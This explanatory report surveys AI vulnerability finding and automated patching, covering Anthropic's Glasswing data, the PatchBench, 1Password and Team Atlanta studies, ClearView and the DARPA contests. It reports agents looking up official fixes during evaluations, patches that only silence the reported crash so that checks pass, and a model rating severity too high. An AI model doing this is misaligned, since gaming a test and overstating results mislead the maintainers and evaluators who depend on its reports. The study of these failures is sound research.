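Anthropic has published the most complete record of what happens after a model flags a possible vulnerability. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and passes some of the findings to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers.

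By 2 November, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate faults from all its models. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Their confirmation is far stronger evidence than a system's own verdict, but the rate may not hold for all the candidates, because the firms review the findings that look most serious first. The confirmed findings also include duplicates of known faults and faults that a maintainer would decline to fix, for example because nobody can normally reach the code. Anthropic calls the 94% a proxy and considers the number of patches more reliable.

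Anthropic sent most of the reported vulnerabilities (3,225 of 5,087) straight to the maintainers without the firms' review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

Judging severity has proved harder than detecting faults. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a review of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. Some months later, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's ratings with those of software maintainers in Anthropic's public ledger. Among the faults that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Inflated ratings push minor faults ahead of serious ones in a queue that is already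 too long.

Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched faults while its ledger listed 202. For curl, he notes, five reported findings turned out to be one vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Some of his doubts were justified. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered several totals in November because many reported findings were duplicates.

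The backlog of reported faults without a known patch has grown even though patching has sped up. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted Anthropic's count as 1,596 faults disclosed and 97 patched, or 6%. By November the patched share had doubled to 12%, but the backlog had grown from 1,499 to 4,458.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found it suspicious in June that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for the data. Anthropic now publishes details of each finding after its disclosure period ends, which partly answers this objection. Anthropic says the number of patches was low because the usual 90-day period for private repair had barely begun, some projects fix faults without announcing it, and maintainers are overloaded. Some maintainers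 had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first of these reasons has weakened with time, and the third looks like the main one. According to Anthropic, a serious fault took two weeks to patch on average. Companies that used one of its other models on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, without having to go through volunteers or coordinate disclosure. Delay also hurts the finders. Garrity counted 18 faults that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

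### How many faults remain

None of these counts reveals how many faults the systems missed, because nobody knows how many there were. One solution is to test a detector on faults that the tester already knows about, as DARPA did in its contest. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, used faults he had previously found in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code to test OpenAI's o3 model. The model found one of them in 8 of 100 runs, according to Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*. At that rate, if the runs are independent, ten runs would find the fault with a probability of

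1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57

and it would take 28 runs to reach 90%. Each extra run is also another chance for false alarms. Current models are much stronger than o3, but the same arithmetic applies to whatever they find only occasionally.

An AI model can miss many vulnerabilities that another model finds in the same code. Zou's team ran several models on 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 confirmed vulnerabilities. The least productive found 139, but every other model, including the most productive one, missed 93 of those.

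Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They tag one catch, release it, and count the tagged fish in a second catch. If the first catch has n₁ fish, the second n₂, and m fish appear in both, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

The two models can have shared at most 139 − 93 = 46 findings, so the estimate for the 14 projects is at least 235 × 139 / 46 ≈ 710 vulnerabilities, about three times what the best model found. This figure is rough because the method assumes that the two searches are independent. If the models specialise in different kinds of fault, as Zou believes, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high, but it is too low if both tend to find the easy faults and miss the same hard ones.

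Later searches also find faults that earlier ones missed. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 working attacks in July 2026, and that its successor produced 948 of the same kind in October. The October run cost more than twice as much, and the kernel had changed a little, but three months of new code can hardly account for the difference. Most of the faults exploited in October were probably already there in July, and a developer who took the July list as complete would have left the unlisted ones in place.

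## How often is an AI system's repair of faulty code correct?

AI coding agents can now stop most of the crashes they are given to repair, but between a fifth and a half of the patches that pass basic checks are wrong. In a September 2026 test of 11 agents on 213 faults, the agents on average stopped the original crash in 83% of cases and correctly repaired the fault in 45%. Other studies from the same year report correct repair rates from 26% to 71%. The rates vary largely because the studies used different tasks and different ways of judging patches.

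### Locating, generating and validating

A repair system first locates the code to change, then generates a candidate patch, and finally validates the patch by running the changed program.

Older tools locate a fault by comparing which lines run in failing and passing tests. One common formula, the Ochiai score, rates how suspicious a line is as

f / √(F · (f + p))

where F is the number of failing tests, and f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. Suppose a program fails one test and passes nine. A line that all ten tests run scores 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. A line that only the failing test and one passing test run scores 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the tool would try changing that line before the other. A language-model agent has more to go on, because it can read the crash report, search the code and run experiments. Both methods lead to code that is involved in the failure, which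 may be a long way from the mistake.

Early tools generated patches by deleting lines, copying lines from elsewhere in the program or filling in templates, such as a check for a missing value. Language models write new code, so they can attempt repairs that no template covers.

To validate a patch, a repair system typically compiles the program, replays the input that caused the crash and runs the project's tests. If the patch fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again. Retrying yields more plausible patches but doesn't necessarily make them more trustworthy. Suppose that each attempt has a 30% chance of producing a correct patch, a 30% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the checks, and a 40% chance of failing them. With three independent attempts, the probability that at least one passes is

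1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94

The chance of getting a correct patch rises from 30% to 47%, but the chance of getting a wrong one also rises.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes how a wrong patch can pass tests, using an example from researchers at Northwestern University. One patch for a crash-causing fault in the PHP programming language corrects the logic as PHP's maintainers did. Another prevents the crash by rejecting any odd-looking input with an error, but some of those inputs are legitimate, so calls that used to work now fail. Both patches pass PHP's existing tests, and only the test the maintainers wrote for this fix distinguishes them.

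Researchers knew about this problem before language models could write code. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues at MIT re-examined the patches of GenProg, a leading repair tool whose developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. They found correct patches for only two. Most of the patches amounted to deleting functionality. Qi's team then built a tool that only deleted functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as GenProg.

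### A crash far from its cause

An agent's repair of mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows what can go wrong when a program crashes in a different place from the mistake. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault through two parts of mruby: a compiler, which translates a program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine, which carries them out. If a function call has up to 14 arguments (the values passed to the function), the compiler passes them one by one. If there are 15 or more, it packs them all into a single list, called an array. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine which form to expect.

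The fault occurs in a statement that replaces part of a string, which uses two argument slots in addition to those for the ordinary arguments. The compiler should therefore start packing arguments into an array at 13 ordinary arguments, since 13 + 2 = 15, but one of its conditions used 14. With 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler passed 15 separate values to a virtual machine that expected an array. The virtual machine treated the first value as the location of an array and read memory it should not have accessed.

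mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent left the compiler alone and added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the value really was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but other routines that read arguments had no such check, so a similar statement that replaced part of an array still triggered the fault. And if the first argument happened to be a genuine array, it passed the new check. The virtual machine then unpacked that array as if it were the entire list of arguments, and the program continued with the wrong values without any sign of trouble.

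The crash report pointed to the virtual machine because such reports list the functions that were active when the program crashed, and the compiler had finished its work by then. Agents often change the listed functions. On SEC-bench, an earlier set of 300 repair tasks that includes the mruby fault, 81% of the patches by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the GPT-5.6 Sol model, changed a listed function. That's the right place to fix many faults, but in 92 of the tasks the developers had made their fix elsewhere. Even on those tasks, 64% of the agent's patches changed a listed function and still passed.

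### Memorised fixes

Codex passed 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks, but SEC-bench checks only whether a repair stops the original crash. The faults and their fixes were also public, so a model's training data may have included the answers.

To estimate how often agents reproduce known fixes, Shen and colleagues scored the similarity between each agent's patch and the developers' patch:

similarity = 0.3·T + 0.3·K + 0.2·S + 0.2·D

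T measures how many short sequences of code the two patches share, and K measures the same thing but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords. S compares the structure of the surrounding code, and D compares how values flow through it. The method ignores comments, so an agent can't lower its score by rewording them. Shen and colleagues treated any score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation. When they compared this threshold with human judgements of similarity on 100 tasks, it produced no false positives and missed very few similar patches.

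About 25% of the patches by three agents scored above the threshold, compared with 11% when the same models received only the vulnerable code and its immediate context, without tools. Shen and colleagues suspect that agents find more context, which helps the model recall the fix. But agents may also be better at working out the right fix, and many faults have one repair that any competent programmer would write in nearly the same way. These explanations can't be distinguished from the score alone, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

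Some agents look up the answer. According to Help Net Security, the Northwestern researchers caught one agent fetching the official fix from the web within its first four actions. Another searched the project's history for an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line. The researchers consider the history search reasonable, since a human developer would do the same. It's a problem only when measuring repair ability, because copying a fix gives little indication of how an agent would handle a fault nobody has fixed yet.

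### The PatchBench test

PatchBench, the test that Shen and colleagues built, makes both shortcuts harder. They started with a public collection of reproducible vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and kept only those that the developers had fixed outside the functions listed in the crash report. They also compared the functions active when the program first reached the faulty code with those active at the crash:

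ρ = (functions on both lists) / (functions on either list)

If the lists have five and six functions and share three, ρ is 3/8. Shen and colleagues dropped any fault with a ρ above 1/2, because its cause would be too easy to find from the crash.

They then put each fault into the newest version of the project that could still take it, and rewrote the nearby code without changing what it did, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops, so that a memorised patch would no longer fit. They also wrote a reference patch for each task by hand, because some of the developers' patches contained unrelated changes and a few did not fix the fault. One of these only changed the format of the test input, so that the old input no longer triggered the crash.

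These steps produced 213 tasks from 32 projects. On the altered tasks, the share of patches above the memorisation threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4% for the three agents that Shen and colleagues checked.

Each agent received the code, the crash report, the crashing input and the tools to compile and run the program, but no web access. A patch solved the task if it stopped the original crash and a range of related ones, and left the program's normal behaviour the same as with the reference patch. The table shows the results for six of the 11 agents and the average for all 11. Atlantis and RoboDuck are two of the top three systems from DARPA's contest, and OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run different models.

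| Agent | Stops original crash | Stops related crashes too | Preserves behaviour | Solves task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
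| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

A benchmark that checked only the original crash would have overstated the average agent's success by a factor of 83.1/45.3 ≈ 1.83. It would also have ranked the agents wrongly, because GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

Almost a third of the tasks (67) were not solved by any agent. When Shen and colleagues raised the budget from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. RoboDuck and Buttercup, another specialised system from the contest, ran the same model as Codex but solved only 29.6% and 42.7% of the tasks. Shen and colleagues attribute most of these two systems' failures to rigid frameworks. Buttercup, for instance, often failed to retrieve the relevant code and so produced no patch.

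Shen and colleagues found through manual review that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed, which would lower Codex's true repair rate to about 55%. They also looked for good patches that the checks had wrongly rejected. Such errors were most likely to come from comparing the program's output with the reference, but all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison were wrong.

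### How the wrong patches fail

Codex stopped the original crash in 207 tasks but failed to solve 81 of them. Shen and colleagues sorted such failures into four patterns.

In 41 of the 81 cases, the agent added a check near the crash that was too narrow. For example, a fault in RDKit, a chemistry library, caused the program to write past the end of a list. Codex enlarged that list just before the write, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values to different lists and crash the program there.

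Some patches stop every known crash but leave the program producing wrong results, because the agent never found the real mistake. In Assimp, a library for 3D models, a loop skipped certain faces of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the crash but changed the number of faces in the result. A program that displayed the model would get the wrong shape.

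Agents also delete the code that crashes. Deletion can be right, as when a program releases the same memory twice and the agent removes the second release. But Buttercup patched nDPI, which identifies types of network traffic, by deleting an entire block that extracted information about encrypted connections. Qi's team found the same kind of patch in 2015.

Agents usually make the mistake of writing a check that is too narrow and prevents only the crash they were given. The rarest pattern is a check that is too broad and rejects valid inputs along with the harmful one.

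The Northwestern study tested a different set of 112 security bugs and found a similar gap. Its researchers ran AI patches against the tests that each project's maintainers had written for the real fix. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. Those tests can reject a correct fix, as happened once when the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file. Telling the agents how to build and test the code raised their success rate on the C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points, with no change to the model.

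### Six complex vulnerabilities

The password manager company 1Password published a much lower figure in August 2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models on six serious vulnerabilities. They chose vulnerabilities that were recent, so that the fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and complex, with official fixes that changed several files, functions or code paths. One of them, Copy Fail, lets a user gain extra privileges on a Linux machine.

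The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 in three modes: a single attempt, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. They also wrote nine prompts for each vulnerability, some of which contained false information about the cause or the fix. With 20 patches per combination, this came to

2 models × 6 vulnerabilities × 3 modes × 9 prompts × 20 = 6,480 patches

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0% of 6,080 patch attempts fixed the vulnerability cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed other behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or both. These figures exclude 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the published fix.

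More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile. For example, in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, user input could reach a component that executed it as code. Both models often patched this by altering dangerous characters in the input before it reached the component, but an attacker could get past such a filter by finding a character it misses. A sound fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so that getting past the filter gains the attacker nothing.

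The 26.0% is an average over prompts with correct and wrong guidance, so it depends on the mix 1Password chose. 1Password's 26 October update gives a clean-fix rate of 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* had reported 65% for correct guidance from the August version, and 1Password's updated summary doesn't explain the difference. The overall 26.0% stayed the same, so the researchers may have changed which patches they count as having correct guidance, rather than regrading them all.

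It matters a great deal which figure is right. A repair system that works alone has to produce its own diagnosis, and some of its diagnoses will be wrong. If 80% are right, the October figures imply a clean-fix rate of

0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 15% ≈ 28%

The same calculation with the August figures gives 55%. If the first estimate is right, better diagnosis would hardly help with faults like these, but if the second is right, it would be one of the best ways to improve the results.

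### Objections to 1Password's study

The two models being tested also graded the patches, both their own and each other's, and the researchers averaged the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws on the paper's later sections, points out that these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time.

Some grading errors may have made the models look more successful than they were. The official fix for Copy Fail, which the graders used as their answer key, contained an error that the Linux maintainers corrected in their next change. The models made the same error in 248 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24. If the graders counted the other 224 as clean, the true share of clean fixes would be nearly four percentage points lower than 1Password reported.

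On the other hand, 1Password now acknowledges feedback that its set-up may have limited what the tools could produce. It says it used default settings, cost limits and some false information to model the constraints that developers face. Many developers use the default settings, so the results are relevant to casual use, but they are weaker evidence of what a well-designed repair system could achieve.

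In September Trail of Bits published a rebuttal that called the benchmark misleading and used data on human and agent patches from its own work. Trail of Bits has a stake because it runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI, and the 1Password paper criticises two of that programme's patches. 1Password had an interest too, because it launched its new research unit with the paper. Hussain (2026) adds in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that the 1Password paper claimed there was little prior work while overlooking obvious examples. That criticism of the paper's scholarship is fair, but it doesn't change the count of failed patches.

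The study also lacks a human baseline, so it is unclear whether 26% is poor or these six vulnerabilities are hard for anyone. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes such a baseline. METR had four software maintainers review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR reports each AI score as a share of 68%. If programmers had scored 68% on 1Password's tasks, the models' 26% would be 38% of the human level. But METR's reviewers also judged code quality, and their tasks were different, so the human baseline on 1Password's tasks could be much higher or lower.

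People don't always fix these vulnerabilities correctly either. The official fix for Copy Fail, for example, was faulty. But one or two examples can't establish how often human fixes are faulty.

### Progress on the same 63 faults

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) offers the clearest evidence of improvement because it repeated an earlier test on 63 crashes from DARPA's contest. In the earlier test, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly repaired 33 of them (52%). In February 2026 the team, which built Atlantis, tested ten combinations of newer models and agents. The best correctly repaired about 45 (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%).

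Each agent had up to three attempts per crash, with automatic checks after each one. Team members then reviewed all 630 results by hand. This makes their verdicts more reliable than a grading model's, although the reviewers disagreed among themselves about a few patches.

The improvement came mostly from a larger share of the passing patches being correct. In the earlier test, 33 patches were correct, about 62% of those that passed the automatic checks, so about 53 passed. The best combination in 2026 produced 45 correct patches, about 80% of those that passed, so about 56 passed. The number of correct patches rose by 12 while the number that passed rose by only about three, so the automatic checks alone would have shown almost no progress.

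The size of the gain is uncertain because Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, and picking the best of ten favours a lucky run. But even the weakest of the ten did better than the 2025 agent, so luck is unlikely to explain all of the gain. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent framework, with the clearest improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

The team found 145 patches that passed the automatic checks but were wrong. The most common problem was a change to the program's normal behaviour. For example, an agent correctly added a check for a missing value but also made the function return early and skip the rest of its work. The second most common problem was treating the symptom instead of the cause. Some agents, for example, enlarged a block of memory when the mistake was a size calculation that was off by one.

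In a further experiment, a model chose the best of several patches for the same fault, all of which had passed the checks. The patches it chose generally did at least as well as those from the best single agent. Three candidates were enough, and adding more didn't reliably help.

### Why the rates differ

The best agent solved 59% of the PatchBench tasks, the best of Team Atlanta's combinations repaired 71% of its crashes, and 1Password's models cleanly fixed 26%. The PatchBench rate is lower than Team Atlanta's even though the PatchBench agents used newer models.

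The choice of faults probably explains much of the gap. Team Atlanta's set covers a wide range of projects and doesn't single out difficult repairs. PatchBench leaves out every fault that the developers fixed in a function listed in the crash report, which removes many of the easier cases. 1Password chose complex vulnerabilities and used only six. Replacing one that the models never fix with one that they always fix would raise the average by about 17 points, however many patches the researchers generate.

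The agents also received different kinds of help. Team Atlanta and PatchBench gave them a crashing input and an accurate crash report, and let them respond to failed checks. Some of 1Password's runs allowed only one attempt, and some of its prompts misdirected the model.

Team Atlanta's 71% and PatchBench's 59% are the best performer's scores in each study, while 1Password's 26% is an average over both models and every prompt. The corresponding average for PatchBench is 45%.

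For a repair system that installs patches without human review, the share of passing patches that are wrong matters more than any of these rates, because those are the patches that would reach users. On that measure, PatchBench and Team Atlanta are closer than their headline figures suggest. Without the comparison against the reference program's output, which is unavailable for a fault that nobody has fixed, 144 of Codex's PatchBench patches would have passed. The comparison exposed 18 of those as wrong, and the 7.1% error rate among the rest implies about nine more:

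(18 + 9) / 144 ≈ 0.19

Team Atlanta's best combination had about 20% wrong, on easier faults but with fewer automatic checks.

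## Can running software be repaired within seconds or minutes?

A repair system can fix some faults in a running program in about five minutes, without human help. Researchers demonstrated this in 2008, long before language models could write usable code. Their system handled a narrow class of faults that a monitor could recognise reliably, and it could remove a bad patch as easily as it had applied it. Without both conditions, it is usually safer to contain the fault quickly and repair it later.

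### ClearView

*Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins, Kim et al., 2009) describes ClearView, a system that patched programs while they ran. ClearView worked directly on machine instructions, so it didn't need source code. It also didn't need a written specification, because it observed normal runs and recorded *invariants*, conditions that held every time the program reached a particular instruction. For example, a variable might never fall below zero, or never exceed the size of a certain block of memory.

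Monitors then checked for jumps to code that the program should not run and writes outside a block of memory. When a monitor detected either failure, it shut the program down before the attack could take effect. After the shutdown, ClearView added checks for the invariants near the point of failure and waited for the attack to recur. If an invariant held in normal runs but broke before the failures, ClearView generated patches to enforce it by changing a value or skipping part of the code.

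ClearView tested these patches on the running program. If the program ran for ten seconds without failing or crashing, the patch counted as a provisional success. Each patch's score was its successes minus its failures, plus a bonus if it had never failed. ClearView always applied the patch with the highest score, so it could replace a patch that later failed.

One attack made the Firefox web browser compute a negative length for a piece of text. The copying routine treated this as a huge positive number and overwrote memory. The length had never been below one in normal runs, so ClearView's patch raised any smaller value to one. Firefox's developers fixed the same fault by cancelling the copy and logging an error. ClearView's patch let more of the normal code run than theirs did, but its method did not establish that one was the right length.

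DARPA hired a security company, Sparta, to test ClearView. Eleven Sparta engineers attacked a small group of computers running Firefox, using ten different exploits. They had full access to ClearView's source code and its developers' notes on its weaknesses. ClearView blocked all ten exploits and produced working patches for seven during the exercise. It later patched two more, one after a configuration change and the other after learning from more web pages. The last fault required a kind of invariant that ClearView could not express.

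ClearView took 4.9 minutes on average to produce a working patch, compared with the 28 days that Perkins and colleagues cite for human maintainers to develop and distribute one. An attack had to occur at least four times before ClearView could stop it without shutting Firefox down. Until then, it protected users by shutting the browser down. Other computers in the group could receive the patch without having been attacked.

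The attackers also tried to trick ClearView into damaging Firefox. Some of its candidate patches crashed the browser, but ClearView discarded them. With the final patches in place, the attackers found no difference in how Firefox displayed 57 ordinary web pages, which is a small sample for a browser. ClearView had also learned its invariants from 12 pages that the researchers chose to exercise features related to known Firefox vulnerabilities, an advantage it wouldn't have against an unexpected fault.

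With all the protection's monitors on, Firefox took 22.7 seconds to load the 57 pages instead of 7.5. Learning made loading over 300 times slower, although a group of computers could share that work. Perkins and colleagues recommend such repairs for programs that must stay available and can tolerate some variation in their results. A payroll program is a poor candidate, since paying the wrong amounts may be worse than stopping.

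### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven machines attacked one another's software and defended their own for more than eight hours without human help. DARPA (2016), which organised the contest, filled custom-made programs with hidden bugs and challenged the machines to find and patch them within seconds. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won.

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the organisers also had to reward machines for keeping their programs useful. fuzyll, in *the only winning move*, gives the score for each program in each round as

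score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

The security score measured how well the program withstood attacks, and the evaluation score measured how well the machine found flaws it could exploit in its rivals' copies. Each could reach 2, according to *Scores as of this round*, a record of one round. The availability score could not exceed 1. *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set*, a contest document, explains that this score combined the functions a patched program retained with its performance. The organisers measured performance by comparing memory use and running time with a baseline.

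Suppose a patch raises a program's security from 1 to 2 but slows it so much that its availability falls from 1 to 0.4. If its evaluation stays at 1, the score drops from 100 to 80, so the machine would have scored higher by leaving the flaw unpatched.

Shellphish, the team that finished third, calculated that a machine that did nothing would have scored 255,678 points and narrowly beaten the team's own machine, according to a passage quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The qualifying round had prevented this strategy by giving a machine no points for a program unless it patched at least one bug, as Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) explains. Doing nothing would have scored so well partly because of the scoring rules, since a real break-in can cost far more than half of a service's value. Still, the calculation shows that the side effects of patching can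 cancel out much of the benefit.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's next contest used real open-source software and gave the teams access to language models. In the 2025 final, seven systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now gives the number of planted flaws as 63, correcting an earlier figure of 70. The systems found 54 of these flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier.

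The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 25, of which the systems patched 12. Contest organisers and members of the winning team helped write the paper.

Some results came much sooner than the 45-minute average for patches. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system, Buttercup, scored points within five minutes of starting one task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the often-quoted $152 as the cost per successful task, which could be a patch, an input that triggers a flaw, or a correct verdict on a bug report. Together, the teams spent $359,000, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. The $8,300 figure overstates the cost of a patch because the money also paid for finding flaws and for several teams working on the same ones.

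A last-minute submission earned half as many points as an immediate one. The systems sent their patches to a scoring server, and nobody installed them in a live service. The contest therefore tested whether the systems could write patches quickly, but not what happens when a wrong patch reaches users.

Keeping the systems running proved as hard as writing patches. Buttercup and RoboDuck, which finished second and third, stopped working partway through the final. Another system crashed after producing more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

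Large programs also take time to build. The winner, Atlantis, allowed 30 minutes per flaw, but compiling the network analysis program Wireshark, with its 4.9 million lines of code, took most of that. A faster language model would not have shortened the compilation. One of Atlantis's agents could patch a certain Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but the system ran out of time in the contest.

### CodeMender and OSS-Fuzz

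Google has connected automatic patching to its fuzzing service, but still has people check the results. CodeMender, an agent built by Google DeepMind, investigates the cause of a vulnerability, writes a patch and tests it. A language model also compares the old and new code for unwanted changes. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that open-source projects had received 72 of its fixes within six months. Researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, although Popa and Flynn describe the agent as "instantly patching new vulnerabilities".

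In July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz now passes the crashes it finds to CodeMender. These crashes are a good starting point for automatic repair because they are reproducible and rarely false alarms. The new service covers only memory-safety faults in C and C++ programs. It confirms that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the input that triggered the fault, and passes its functional tests. A Google engineer then reviews the patch before the project's maintainers receive it.

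Google calls this review a temporary measure for the test phase. Kilian and Ingram don't report how many patches the engineers reject, a number that would help show whether Google could safely end the review. Even without the review, a maintainer would have to accept each patch and release a new version before users benefited.

CodeMender can also prepare software to react faster to future faults. Attackers had previously used a memory fault in libwebp, an image library, to break into iPhones. Google used CodeMender to annotate parts of the library so that the compiler inserts checks on memory access. These checks can stop an out-of-bounds write as it happens. Engineers can review such a change without rushing because it is made before an attack.

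### AI agents on call

Live services also fail for reasons unrelated to security, such as a wrong setting or an overloaded database. Site reliability engineers keep these services running, and several benchmarks now test whether AI agents can do their job.

*SRE-Marathon* (September 2026) tests agents over a sustained period with noisy alerts and overlapping faults. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, which is a composite score and not the percentage of faults fixed. The agents could often locate a fault, but as the workload grew, they rarely repaired it in time.

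In *SREGym* (2026), agents that correctly diagnosed an individual failure restored the service in 68% to 89% of cases, depending on the agent. After a wrong initial diagnosis, they restored it in 22% to 62%. Some of these agents corrected themselves when the failure persisted, while others applied a familiar remedy that matched the symptoms without understanding the cause.

A working service is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the fault. Suppose that an agent diagnoses 70% of failures correctly and restores the service in 80% of those cases, but in only 40% of the others. It succeeds overall in

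0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

or 68% of cases, and about one in six of those successes (0.12 out of 0.68) began with a wrong diagnosis. Unless the agent later corrected itself, the cause may still be there.

*Incident-Arena* (October 2026), a benchmark of 20 tasks on live systems, describes a similar weakness in earlier evaluations, which could pass an agent if every service was running after the repair. That check resembles replaying a crash to test a patch, and it can miss lost data or wrong results. *Incident-Arena* also cites a study, R2Act, in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action. The rates in these benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but none of them supports letting an agent act without restrictions in a live service.

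### Containing a fault first

Operators can often limit the damage before anyone understands the fault. One exploit in the ClearView exercise used a malicious GIF image. Firefox's code for handling an extension of the GIF format did not check whether a number in the file was negative, so an attacker could use the file to overwrite memory.

A filter could block GIF files with a negative number in that position before the browser processes them. It can take effect within seconds and leaves the program unchanged. However, attackers can get around the filter if its rule is too narrow, and users will lose legitimate images if the rule is too broad. The machines in the 2016 contest could also install network filters instead of replacing a vulnerable program.

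Switching off the GIF extension would close the whole route, and Firefox's developers eventually removed the extension altogether. Many online services have a *feature flag*, a setting that the program reads while running, so that an operator can turn off a feature without installing a new version. AI agents don't always consider turning a feature off. When Team Atlanta tested agents on a variant of a well-known fault in the logging library Log4j, many restricted a dangerous lookup feature that they should have disabled.

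A deployment system can also roll back a faulty update automatically when errors or response times exceed a set limit. For example, a service that handles 1,000 requests a minute with a 0.5% error rate normally produces about five errors a minute. If an update raises the rate to 3%, there will be about 30 errors in the first minute, and the system can roll back at once. But a new fault that affects one request in 100,000 will occur only about once every 100 minutes, so an automatic rollback will probably come late or not at all.

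Unlike a patch, these actions don't require the system to work out what the code should have done. Their main drawbacks, such as blocked images, a missing feature or the loss of a recent update, are also easier to predict. But a rollback can still go wrong, particularly if the old version cannot read data that the new one has written.

### What fast changes have cost

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, a technician had failed to install new trading code on one of Knight's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an abandoned function. On the eighth server, that setting started the old function, which kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled.

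Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. This made the problem worse, because those servers still contained the old function and now ran it too. The system made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

The rollback failed because the old version had been safe only while nothing used that setting. Stopping all outgoing orders would have worked without a diagnosis. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute, so an automatic limit on orders could have prevented most of it. Knight could not cancel most of the trades, even though it could reinstall its software.

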